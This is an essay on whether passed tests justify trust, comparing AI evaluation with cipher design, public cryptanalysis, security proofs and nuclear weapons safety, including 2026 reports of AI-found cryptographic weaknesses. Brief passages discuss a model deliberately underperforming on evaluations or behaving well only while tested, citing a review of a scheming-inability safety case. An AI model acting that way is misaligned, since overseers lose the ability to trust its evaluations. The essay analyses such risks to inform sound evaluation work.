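# How cryptography, nuclear weapons safety and high-security computing justify trust, and what that shows about testing AI

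## Why do cryptography and nuclear weapons enter the argument about testing AI?

Developers of large AI models and the outside evaluators they work with rely heavily on tests to judge whether a model is safe to release. They give the model tasks and questions, some meant to provoke bad behaviour, and record what it does. Engineers use *assurance* to mean the evidence and argument for believing that a system has a required property. When that evidence is mostly a record of passed tests, with no proof or design argument behind it, the result is test-based trust. Much of the present confidence in AI systems is of this kind.

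People disagree about whether good test results can be enough to justify trusting a system that might do great harm. Cryptography and nuclear weapons safety serve as precedents because specialists in both fields have had to vouch for systems without waiting to see whether they failed, since a failure could be disastrous. Both fields also have a reputation for not accepting a good test record as sufficient evidence. The argument that leads to these precedents has four steps: an asymmetry in what tests can show, an objection, a reply, and a counter-reply.

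### The dispute in four steps

One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this logical asymmetry central to his account of science. The claim "This system is safe" has the same form if it means that the system will never fail dangerously. Dijkstra (1972) applied the point to software in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*. He called testing a very effective way to find bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence", and he wanted programmers to develop a proof of correctness alongside the program.

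Computer security has the same problem, because the events it tries to rule out lie in the future. Herley (2016) observed in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a breach shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. A system with no known hole may be sound, or it may have a hole that nobody has found. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) applies this argument to AI alignment, the work of keeping a capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values. Alignment researchers have to give evidence that something is absent, and a general-purpose model accepts a practically unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance.

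The exception is a function with finitely many inputs. A tester can try them all, and the tests then amount to a proof, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which a computer running a billion tests a second can try in under five seconds. But a prompt of just ten words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, already allows 10^40 possibilities, which is far too many to test.

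Critics answer that the same argument would also count against testing that the public already accepts, such as crash tests for cars and wind tunnel tests for aircraft. Nobody has proved that a given airliner will land safely, and no drug trial covers every patient who will later take the drug. Brucker (2016) makes the point in *Dijkstra's Aircraft* with a thought experiment, asking whether readers would rather board an aircraft that had been tested or one that had been verified. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* by Boaz Barak (2025), a computer scientist at Harvard. Barak also notes that people already keep corporations and large software systems under control without fully understanding them.

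The aviation figure describes a service record, though, and fatal crashes were part of how the industry built that record. Barak adds that the industry took 50 years to cut fatalities per passenger-kilometre by a factor of roughly 100, and he does not think AI developers have that long. Engineers trust a bridge mainly because they calculate from the physics of beams and then make the beams perhaps twice as strong as the calculation requires. They use the load test to catch a mistake or a phenomenon they overlooked. Nobody knows which number in a language model to double to get a similar safety margin. So the critics are right that people trust many things without proof, but in their best examples that trust depends on more than tests.

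Defenders of the asymmetry also reply that some systems, unlike a bridge in the wind, face an intelligent adversary who looks for the conditions under which the system fails and brings them about. Scrambling and unscrambling a million messages correctly shows that a cipher works, but it shows almost nothing about whether an eavesdropper can read them. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, an audit of twelve studies of encryption keys derived from biological sources, found several cases in which researchers mistakenly offered a pass on a battery of randomness tests as evidence of cryptographic strength. A pass shows that the output looks random, but an attacker may still be able to reproduce it. Of the 24 security claims in the audit, 10 had partial support and none had full support.

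Nuclear weapons designers must meet what they call the always/never requirement: a weapon must always work when properly ordered and must never detonate otherwise. They must also plan for thieves and saboteurs, and test results alone could not justify the word "never" unless they crashed and burned an enormous number of warheads. Defenders of the comparison conclude that AI models pose the same kind of problem as ciphers and warheads, because users try to trick a model and the model might behave well only while being tested. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, objects to the comparison, arguing that most fields are unlike computer security and get by without its habits of suspicion.

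People who make the counter-reply accept the comparison but question its value. Full verification would require a proof that covers the whole real system and its surroundings and leaves no assumption untested. Nobody has such a proof for a cipher, a computer or a warhead. Herley notes that a security proof has to start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. Attackers sometimes violate those assumptions. When NIST, the US standards agency, was choosing a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, one candidate, DFC, came with a claim of "provable" security. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* describes attacks on reduced versions of DFC that fell outside the mathematical model behind that claim. DFC's designers conceded that provable security is "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability". *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims in general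 must evolve through successive counterexamples, as scientific theories do in Popper's account.

*Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, has a section headed "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible". The second half goes too far. The theorem it relies on, the halting problem, rules out a single procedure that decides the question for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program. The essay's practical estimate, that probably no more than a few non-trivial pieces of software could go a year with million-dollar rewards for bugs without a payout, is harder to dismiss.

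### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n of those inputs independently. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all 3,000 inputs in a test pass, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system that failed more often would fail on none of them less than 5% of the time.

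Popper's asymmetry applies to the claim that a system *never* fails, so it does not affect this result. One failure does not necessarily refute the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. With a single failure in 3,000 trials, the same reasoning raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

Under this rule, a limit of one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. The rule also requires the trials to be independent and representative of the inputs the system will receive in use. Testing 3,000 rewordings of one question is closer to running one trial than 3,000. For AI, representativeness is the harder condition to satisfy. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), well-designed behavioural tests can put empirical bounds on a model's compliance within the regime that the testers covered, but they do not measure behaviour outside it. This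 gap matters even without an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that certain faults of AI agents, such as relying on outdated information, may show up only in real-world use.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

An adversary attacks the second condition. Suppose a program accepts any 64-bit number and misbehaves on exactly one of them, such as a master password that a programmer left in the code. There are 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 quintillion, so a million random tests (roughly 2^20) have about a 2^−44 chance, or one in 18 trillion, of hitting the bad one. The tester will almost certainly see a million passes and report a failure rate below 3 in a million. That is correct for random inputs, and the actual rate is far lower. But an attacker who reads the code can work out the number, type it in and make the program fail on the first try.

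The arithmetic behind the 3/n rule was correct, but the rate it gave applied only to inputs drawn in a particular way, and the attacker drew them differently. More random testing would not solve this, because covering every input would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

The attacker in this example has an advantage over the tester only because of a shortcut. Someone who can only guess faces the same odds as the tester, and cryptographers design ciphers in the hope of leaving attackers with nothing better than guessing. A random test cannot reveal whether a shortcut exists. Testers can look for one by playing the attacker, which AI developers call red-teaming, but the 3/n rule then no longer applies, because inputs that an expert chose as likely to cause harm are not a representative sample. If none of them causes harm, the developer has learned something about how hard the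 system is for those testers to break in that amount of time, but has no failure rate to report.

Developers can fix what such testers find without removing the weakness. *Security Mindset* describes a client whose website had a flaw that let an outsider plant code in its pages. After each yearly test, the client's developers wrote more elaborate filters to stop the attack in the latest report. The filters would have passed any test built from the previous year's attacks, but the next year the tester got through the same form with a different attack.

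### Three claims about tests

People who disagree about testing AI are often defending different claims. Some think tests are worthless, some think tests alone are not enough, and some think only full verification is enough.

The 3/n rule is enough to show that tests have some value. Hardly anyone denies this, though critics of the asymmetry often argue as if someone had. Even Dijkstra, who thought only a proof could significantly raise confidence in a program, granted that testing can be very effective at exposing bugs.

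The position that tests alone are insufficient is much stronger. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, which used evaluations to argue that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that some of the tests were narrow and that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Its more basic objection is that tests of a black box's behaviour cannot on their own give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment needs. The reviewers based this objection on experience in safety-critical industries, where the danger is often a plain accident. Navaie makes a compatible argument. Clinical trials cannot cover every patient but still make claims about treatments more reliable, so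 AI safety researchers should aim for evidence that outsiders can check and contest, without expecting certainty from it.

The demand for full or nearly full verification can rest on either of two claims, which a participant in the forum discussion *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) distinguished. The normative claim is that building powerful AI without proof-level guarantees would be irresponsible, given what is at stake. The empirical claim is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without something like a proof. Some people who had agreed with the empirical claim turned out, on further discussion, to hold only the normative one. Another participant pointed out that a proof would first require a formal definition of "running this AI system will be beneficial", and that writing this definition is an informal, error-prone step. Researchers could gain confidence in the definition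 only by looking for flaws and failing to find them, so the proof would rest on the kind of evidence it was supposed to replace.

Herley gives a further reason for caution, which is that a claim like "only verified systems are secure" cannot be refuted. It makes verification a necessary condition for security, so refuting it would take a system that is secure but unverified, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure. Similarly, an unverified cipher's long clean record cannot refute the claim that full verification is necessary. Herley counts this against demands for full verification, because new evidence can justify adding a safeguard but can never justify removing one.

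The "proves too much" objection therefore weakens the claims that tests are worthless and that only full verification is enough. It does little to weaken the claim that tests alone are not enough, because bridges and airliners have design arguments behind them as well as tests. If practitioners in cryptography and nuclear weapons also stop short of full verification, those fields can support at most this middle claim.

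The value of these precedents depends on two questions. The first is whether the objection to testing holds only where there is an adversary. Nuclear weapons fit that view poorly, because designers have to show that a weapon will not go off in an aircraft fire or a lightning strike, and neither has intentions. The second is whether the adversarial fields meet the standard that people cite them for, or whether they base their trust in ciphers, computers and warheads on a mixture of proof, attempted attacks, design and judgement that falls well short of it.

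## How does a cipher earn trust by surviving attack?

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message into apparent nonsense, which only someone with the right key can turn back. One cipher, the one-time pad, is provably unbreakable, but its key has to be as long as the message, so few people can use it. Nobody has such a proof for the ciphers in everyday use. Their designers publish them, and outside experts spend years trying to break them, a process known as public attack. Banks and governments trust the ciphers they use mainly because those ciphers have survived it.

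### Why designers publish

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a language teacher in Paris, set out six requirements for a military cipher, including that it should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and usually put it more strongly: a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a design built into thousands of devices takes years, and the enemy can learn that design from a single captured device.

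Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the enemy knows the design, but they don't have to publish it. They publish so that outsiders can look for flaws. From the 1990s, police and emergency services in many countries used radios with secret ciphers from the TETRA radio standard. Researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio. They reported in 2023 that one of them, TEA1, cut its 80-bit key down to 32 bits, a weakness more than two decades old that lets an ordinary computer try every key within minutes.

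A cipher designed in secret can also be a good one. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, designed a cipher called Skipjack in secret and declassified it in 1998. Skipjack scrambles data in 32 repeated steps, called rounds. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack on a version with 31 of those rounds, but it did not extend to all 32. The NSA's own attackers seem to have done their job well, but outsiders could not check that until they could see the design.

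### The AES competition

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit a replacement for its ageing Data Encryption Standard (DES). It accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and cut them to five finalists in 1999: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. In October 2000 it announced the winner, Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

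The competition gave some of the world's best cryptographers a reason to attack one another's work. Audience members found weaknesses in MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's candidate, at the conference where its designers presented it. The Twofish team published some of the best attacks on Rijndael.

Most of these attacks were on weakened versions. The 128-bit version of AES scrambles each 16-byte block of a message in ten rounds, and an attacker who cannot break all ten can try a version with four, then five, then six. Cryptographers call the gap between the best known attack and one that would break the deployed system the security margin. Designers can widen it by adding rounds.

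| Rounds attacked (AES, 128-bit key) | Published | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1998 | 2^9 encryptions |
| 6 | 1998 | 2^72 |
| 6 | 2000 | 2^44 |
| 7 | 2000 | 2^120, using nearly every possible block |
| 7 | 2013 | just under 2^100 |
| 10 (full cipher) | 2011, refined in 2015 | 2^126 |
| 10, by trying every key | | 2^128 |

In two years, attackers cut the computation needed for the six-round attack by a factor of about 270 million, and they later cut it for the seven-round attack by a factor of at least a million. They made almost no progress towards the full ten rounds. The 2011 attack by Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger covers the full cipher, but it is close to an efficient way of trying every key and reduces the work by a factor of only about four. With this attack, a machine making a billion billion attempts a second would still need 2.7 trillion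 years.

Users learn more from this record than they would from a list of passed tests, because it shows how far attackers have got and how fast they are progressing.

NIST still had to decide how much security margin was enough. By 2000, attacks had reached only nine of Serpent's 32 rounds, and NIST called Serpent's margin high and Rijndael's adequate. NIST chose Rijndael anyway, largely because the cipher ran fast on many kinds of hardware. The NSA later approved AES for top-secret information. That gives a different reason to trust the cipher, because the agency has its own attackers and was relying on AES to protect American secrets.

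Daemen and Rijmen also proved that differential and linear cryptanalysis, the two best-understood kinds of attack, must get through at least 25 of the cipher's substitution steps across any four rounds. This makes the standard forms of both attacks infeasible. The argument does not cover other kinds of attack, so trust that AES can resist those depends on many able people having tried and failed to break it.

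Those people were mostly attacking the mathematics. In 2000 NIST judged that the table look-ups in Rijndael were not vulnerable to attackers who time a computer's calculations. Five years later Daniel Bernstein recovered a complete AES key from a server by timing its replies. This worked because a processor takes slightly longer to fetch some table entries than others. The flaw was in a common way of programming the cipher, not in its mathematics, and the competition's reviewers had missed it.

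### Why randomness tests count for little

NIST also ran statistical tests on the candidates to check whether their output looked random. Failing such a test is a bad sign, since a visible pattern may help an attacker, but a weak cipher can easily pass. Rijndael's output already looks random after four rounds, yet Daemen and Rijmen's own attack on four rounds recovers the key from about 500 chosen messages.

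The Mersenne Twister, a random-number generator widely used in simulations, passes a well-known set of randomness tests called Diehard. But anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can work out its internal state with simple algebra and predict every number that follows.

A standard battery of tests checks a generator for a fixed list of patterns, without using any knowledge of how the generator works. A cryptographer who has spent six months studying the specification can attack it by looking for relationships that hold only in that design, and is therefore a far better tester than any battery.

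### How much is survival worth?

Public attack is a form of testing, so surviving it does not prove a cipher secure. Cryptographers still put a great deal of trust in the result, because the attackers are skilled, know the design, and can make a career out of breaking it. They don't trust tests by people who are not trying hard to break the system. So it is only half right to cite cryptography as a field that refuses to trust tests.

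How much trust a clean record deserves depends on how likely the cipher was to have a flaw and how likely attackers were to find it. Suppose a new cipher has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and attackers would find such a flaw 90% of the time. Of 1,000 ciphers like this, 100 have a flaw. Attackers find 90 of the flaws and miss 10. Of the 910 remaining ciphers, 10, or about 1.1%, are unsafe.

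Now suppose that the attackers find only half of the flaws. They miss 50, so 950 ciphers survive, of which about 5.3% are unsafe. In both cases the public record shows only that nobody has broken the cipher, but the remaining risk is now almost five times as high. In general, if p is the chance that a cipher has a flaw before testing and d is the chance that attackers would find the flaw, the chance that a surviving cipher has a flaw is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

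Nobody has measured d, the chance that a team would find a flaw if one existed. Years of survival are a poor substitute, because a cipher that was neglected for ten years has been tested less than one that skilled analysts attacked hard for a year. A second team may not add much either. If two teams each have an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw, surviving both lowers the risk to 2.7%. If the second team has the same training and tries the same ideas, the risk stays near 5.3%, where the first team left it. Similarly, testing an AI with 3,000 rewordings of one question amounts to little more than one test.

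Attackers may also find a flaw and keep quiet. In 1990 Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking DES and similar ciphers. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, revealed in 1994 that his team had known the method in 1974 and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. The designers had used their knowledge to strengthen DES, but for about 16 years a cipher could look sound to academics while a few people in government and industry knew how to attack it.

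### The failures of 2022

Large enough quantum computers, if engineers can build them, would break most of the public-key cryptography that lets strangers set up a secure connection over the internet. In 2016 NIST therefore called for post-quantum replacements, and it accepted 69 submissions the following year. In 2022 researchers broke two of the more successful ones.

Rainbow, a digital signature method from 2005, had reached the final round. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, which described an attack that recovered the secret key for the smallest version of Rainbow's second-round design in 53 hours on average. There had been some warning, because Beullens had already reduced Rainbow's security margin with an attack in 2020.

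SIKE was broken more suddenly. It let two people agree on a secret key, using a method based on an idea from 2011. In that method, each person takes a secret walk through a huge network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves and publishes the curve where the walk ends. To get the key, an eavesdropper has to reconstruct one of the walks. In the smallest version of SIKE, one of the walks has 137 steps with about three choices at each, so there are around 10^65 possible routes.

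For the two walks to produce a shared key, each person also has to publish some extra points on the final curve. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed how to use those points to check a guess about a small part of the walk without knowing the rest. An attacker could then recover the walk piece by piece, with a manageable number of checks for each piece. Their program found the key in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE had gone unbroken for about eleven years, and NIST had advanced it to another round of study only weeks earlier.

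A security margin is measured from the best known attack, so it offers good protection against gradual improvements to old methods but very little against a different method. SIKE's margin had looked enormous because the best general attack known before that summer would have taken far too long to be practical. Christophe Petit had exploited the extra points in 2017 to attack unusual variants of the scheme, but researchers had nothing like AES's rounds to judge how close his attack came to breaking SIKE itself.

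Castryck and Decru's central tool was a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, so it was available for as long as SIKE existed, but it came from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers followed. The true value of d in the calculation above was much lower than people had inferred from eleven years of scrutiny, because the attackers did not know the relevant mathematics.

For new public-key systems, the starting risk is also well above 10%. By Bernstein's 2023 count, attacks had shown that about half of the 69 submissions were less secure than they were supposed to be. If the starting risk p is 50%, a system that survives attackers who find 90% of flaws still has a 9% chance of being flawed, or 33% if the attackers find only half.

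Both schemes failed before NIST made them standards, so in that sense the competition worked. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they paired it with X25519, an established elliptic-curve method, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both.

### Weaknesses that "have always existed"

In late 2026 the established methods came under suspicion too. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Human attackers had therefore missed them for as long as the systems had been in use.

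The companies said that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were not an immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to a set of papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had released on 30 November. They also said that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not disclose the affected systems, the cost of an attack, their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

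The government had spoken first, on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies endorsed the call for speed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the problem was.

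Outsiders could only look for clues in the NSA's guidance. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, noticed that the agency's list of methods for operators to look for included the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, the other main public-key system on today's internet. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that these curves, which include the standard curve P-256 and the one used by X25519, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". If he is right, anyone who recorded the 2019 traffic that SIKE and X25519 protected together now has reason to doubt both.

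Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident that the same list pointed to a discovery. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified larger curves and RSA with long keys, so its new list would probably have looked much the same without one. That is a good objection to Valsorda's inference, but other evidence also suggests a discovery. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who helped design Twofish, added to his post *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a reliable source had told him someone had broken P-256. The companies and the government have not confirmed this.

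Schneier also warned that cryptographers call a system "broken" if an attack works faster than it should, even if the attack needs more computing power than anyone has. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, or around 11 trillion years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second. On the same machine, an attack of 2^100 steps would take about 40,000 years, and one of 2^80 steps would take two weeks. Cryptographers would call P-256 broken in either of these last two cases, but only the second would let anyone read messages, and the public does not know which is closer to the truth. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

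### Which systems are most exposed?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of the field, thinks these events are a sign of health. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that AI gives researchers a powerful new tool for challenging old assumptions and finding stronger ones. She thinks an absence of attacks is not enough to justify trust in cryptography, and that people should trust it because it withstands rigorous scrutiny and changes in response to discoveries. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in this view because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the AES competition supports her point.

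Her argument works better for the field than for its users. When attackers break a system, cryptographers learn from the failure and build a better one. But the people who relied on the old system cannot take back messages that an eavesdropper has already copied, and the NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to read later. Scrutiny helps these users only if it finds the weakness before they send their messages.

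On 30 November, before the government's announcement, Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, ranked cryptographic systems by how exposed they were to AI systems with superhuman mathematical skill. He thought public-key systems more vulnerable than symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one key. A public-key system rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a certain mathematical problem takes too long to solve, and such a problem has a clean structure that a mathematician can try to exploit. A symmetric cipher consists mostly of deliberately messy scrambling, and its designers can add more.

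Schneier considered the new lattice-based systems the most at risk of the public-key systems, because researchers have studied them for the shortest time. He considered RSA and Diffie-Hellman, which date from the 1970s, the least at risk, with elliptic curves in between. He quoted Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the Signal messaging app, as saying that AI models may be especially good at connecting specialities that no one person knows. Factoring large numbers, the problem behind RSA, has been famous for centuries, so a mathematician in almost any field who made a relevant advance would probably have noticed the connection. SIKE fits Marlinspike's comment well, since two cryptographers broke it with a theorem from a neighbouring field that had gone unused for years.

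The NSA was urging people to leave older systems for the main post-quantum standards. These are lattice systems, which Schneier had ranked as the riskiest, and he wrote that the advice surprised him. The advice makes sense if someone already has an attack on elliptic curves and nobody has a practical one on the lattice standards, because a known weakness in an old system can outweigh the higher prior risk of a new one. Such an attack would also mean that age, which is most of what the ranking measures, is only a rough guide to safety, since elliptic-curve cryptography dates from 1985 and people have had four decades to study it.

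In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), Schneier is fairly calm about AI cryptanalysis because he trusts cryptographers' habit of over-engineering. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is more pessimistic. The habit is a good reason for calm about AES, which has three spare rounds and has seen attackers make only slow progress in a quarter-century. It is a weaker reason for calm about public-key systems, where SIKE lost its whole security margin in a day.

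### Should the attackers stop?

The government has done more than urge people to upgrade. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research by AI companies (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such work at the agency's request. Google's work had been stopped since November and, according to one of the sources, Anthropic's since October. VandeHei confirmed the request the same day but wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

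The possible rules include security clearances for people who do sensitive work, limits on what commercial users can do with AI models, and a "first look" for the NSA at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

The case for restraint has some merit, because an attack that leaks before users have upgraded could do great damage. VandeHei also reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

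Goldwasser supports caution about publishing discoveries, but not slowing discovery itself. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2026) had made a similar point a week earlier, writing, "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers."

Secrecy also makes a clean public record weaker evidence that a cipher is sound. Take the earlier example of 1,000 ciphers, 100 of them flawed, with attackers who find 90 of the flaws, but suppose the attackers may publish only half of what they find. The public then hears of 45 breaks. Of the 955 ciphers with a clean public record, 55 have a flaw, or 5.8%. That is slightly worse than the result for attackers who were only 50% likely to find a flaw but published everything.

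In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew. He points out that the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and that only people with access to classified information can say what it had found. The history of differential cryptanalysis makes the question reasonable. If one agency sees every important result first, outsiders will have even less reason to treat public silence as good news.

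### Reporting the attacks that fail

A panel of outside experts has suggested a way to learn more from the absence of published breaks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) formed in November 2026 to assess discoveries by AI systems. In its first statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which dealt with Anthropic's lattice papers, the panel asked AI companies to share their failed attacks as well as their successful ones, including what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

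Researchers seldom publish failed attacks because journals have little reason to print them, so nobody can tell a system that withstood a hundred serious attempts from one that hardly anyone tried to break. A record of failures would help to distinguish them. AI companies are well placed to keep one because they can log the computing time and methods a model used, which no one has ever done for the world's mathematicians.

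A model could spend a million hours on ideas that were never going to work, so the hours it spends don't measure its skill. We could estimate d directly by giving the model systems with known flaws and counting how many flaws it finds. SIKE would be an obvious choice, but a current model has probably read Castryck and Decru's paper. A fair trial would need a model whose training data stopped before July 2022, or new schemes with planted flaws, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

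Anthropic has already told the panel that it found no improvement in attacks by non-quantum computers on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on the group of lattice systems with less internal structure. CIRG called this "meaningful evidence" for the security of the less structured group. Valsorda was similarly reassured about the NIST standards, reasoning that the companies had evidently been attacking them and had found nothing practical. How reassuring these results are depends on how much effort went into the attacks, and the companies' statement of 5 December gave no figures for that.

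## What does a proof of cryptographic security prove?

Public attack gives evidence about the attackers who have tried to break a system. Cryptographers use mathematical proofs to cover attackers who have not tried yet, including those whose methods nobody has invented. Most of these proofs are conditional, showing that nobody can break the scheme if a certain mathematical problem takes too long to solve.

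### Games and advantages

"Unbreakable" is too vague to prove, so cryptographers first define security as a game with exact rules. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced this approach in the 1980s, and Barthe (2026) writes in *Formalization of Security* that the overwhelming majority of modern cryptographic proofs use their model.

In one common game, a referee picks a secret key and tosses a coin. The attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length. The referee encrypts the left message in every pair if the coin landed heads, or the right message in every pair if it landed tails. The attacker sees the ciphertexts and has to guess whether they encrypt the left or the right messages.

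A blind guess is right half the time, so cryptographers measure an attacker's *advantage* over guessing. This is the chance that the attacker answers "left" when the referee encrypts the left messages, minus the chance that the attacker answers "left" when the referee encrypts the right ones. A blind guesser has an advantage of 0, and an attacker who is never wrong has an advantage of 1. The scheme is secure in this game if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage.

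The rules are deliberately strict: a cipher can fail even if the attacker never decrypts anything. Suppose a cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker submits the pair "yes" and "yes", then the pair "yes" and "no". If the two ciphertexts match, the referee is encrypting the left message in each pair, and if they differ, the right. The attacker wins every time. An eavesdropper could use the same weakness to notice when a general repeats an order.

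### A reduction, step by step

A reduction is a proof that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem assumed to be hard. In a small example, Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody can tell a scheme's ciphertexts from random strings of the same length with an advantage greater than some tiny number ε. From this they prove that the scheme is secure in the left-or-right game.

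Suppose Eve is good at the left-or-right game. Bob has a sealed box that takes in messages and returns either real encryptions or random strings, and he wants to know which. He doesn't know how to find out, so he gets Eve to play. Whenever she submits a pair of messages, he feeds the left one to the box and hands her the output.

Eve sees exactly the left version of the game if the box is real, and noise if it is random. Bob can therefore use her answer as his guess about the box. By assumption his advantage is at most ε, so swapping the left encryptions for noise can change Eve's chance of answering "left" by at most ε.

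Now Bob feeds the box the right-hand messages instead. With a random box, this makes no difference to Eve, because the noise does not depend on the message and the two messages have the same length. With a real box, she sees the right version of the game. By the same argument as before, replacing the noise with encryptions of the right-hand messages changes her chance of answering "left" by at most another ε.

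Eve's advantage is therefore at most 2ε. If nobody can tell the ciphertexts from noise with an advantage above 2^−80, nobody can win the left-or-right game with an advantage above 2^−79.

The reduction covers every attacker at once, so Bob doesn't need to know how Eve works. She could be a student with a pencil, an AI model, or a mathematician using a theorem from the year 2090. A test covers only the attacker it tries, and for eleven years no tester thought to try Kani's theorem on SIKE. A reduction also covers attackers who use that theorem, as long as the assumption holds against it.

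The proof does not cover every possible Eve. Bob needs slightly more computing time than Eve, so if she needs a trillion years, he learns nothing useful. The proof also assumes that Eve does only what the game allows, which here is to submit messages and read ciphertexts, so it does not cover an Eve who times the computer's replies.

### What a loose bound is worth

Bob's chance of success in that example was at least half of Eve's, so the reduction lost at most a factor of two. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if it loses almost nothing in this way, and loose if it loses a large factor. The size of the loss matters when choosing a key length.

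RSA signatures show how the loss arises. An RSA public key contains an exponent and a large number N, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can raise a number to that exponent and take the remainder after dividing by N, but only someone who knows the primes is supposed to be able to undo this, which is called inverting RSA. In a full-domain-hash signature, the signer runs the message through a hash function, which scrambles it into a number between 0 and N, and then inverts RSA on that number. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the exponent, taking the remainder and comparing the result with the message's hash.

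Jean-Sébastien Coron published the standard reduction for this scheme in 2000. Suppose Eve can forge signatures, and Bob wants to invert RSA on a target number y. Eve expects to see some genuine signatures before she forges a new one, but Bob cannot produce them the usual way because he does not know the primes. The proof therefore lets Bob choose the hash values. He picks a random number r, raises it to the exponent, and declares the result to be the hash of the message Eve wants signed. Then r is a valid signature that he can give her.

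A forgery on such a message would be useless to Bob, since he could have signed it himself. So for a small fraction f of messages, he multiplies the hash value by y. If Eve forges a signature on one of these, he can divide it by r to invert RSA on y. But he cannot sign these messages for her, so the method works only if she requests no signatures on them and then forges one.

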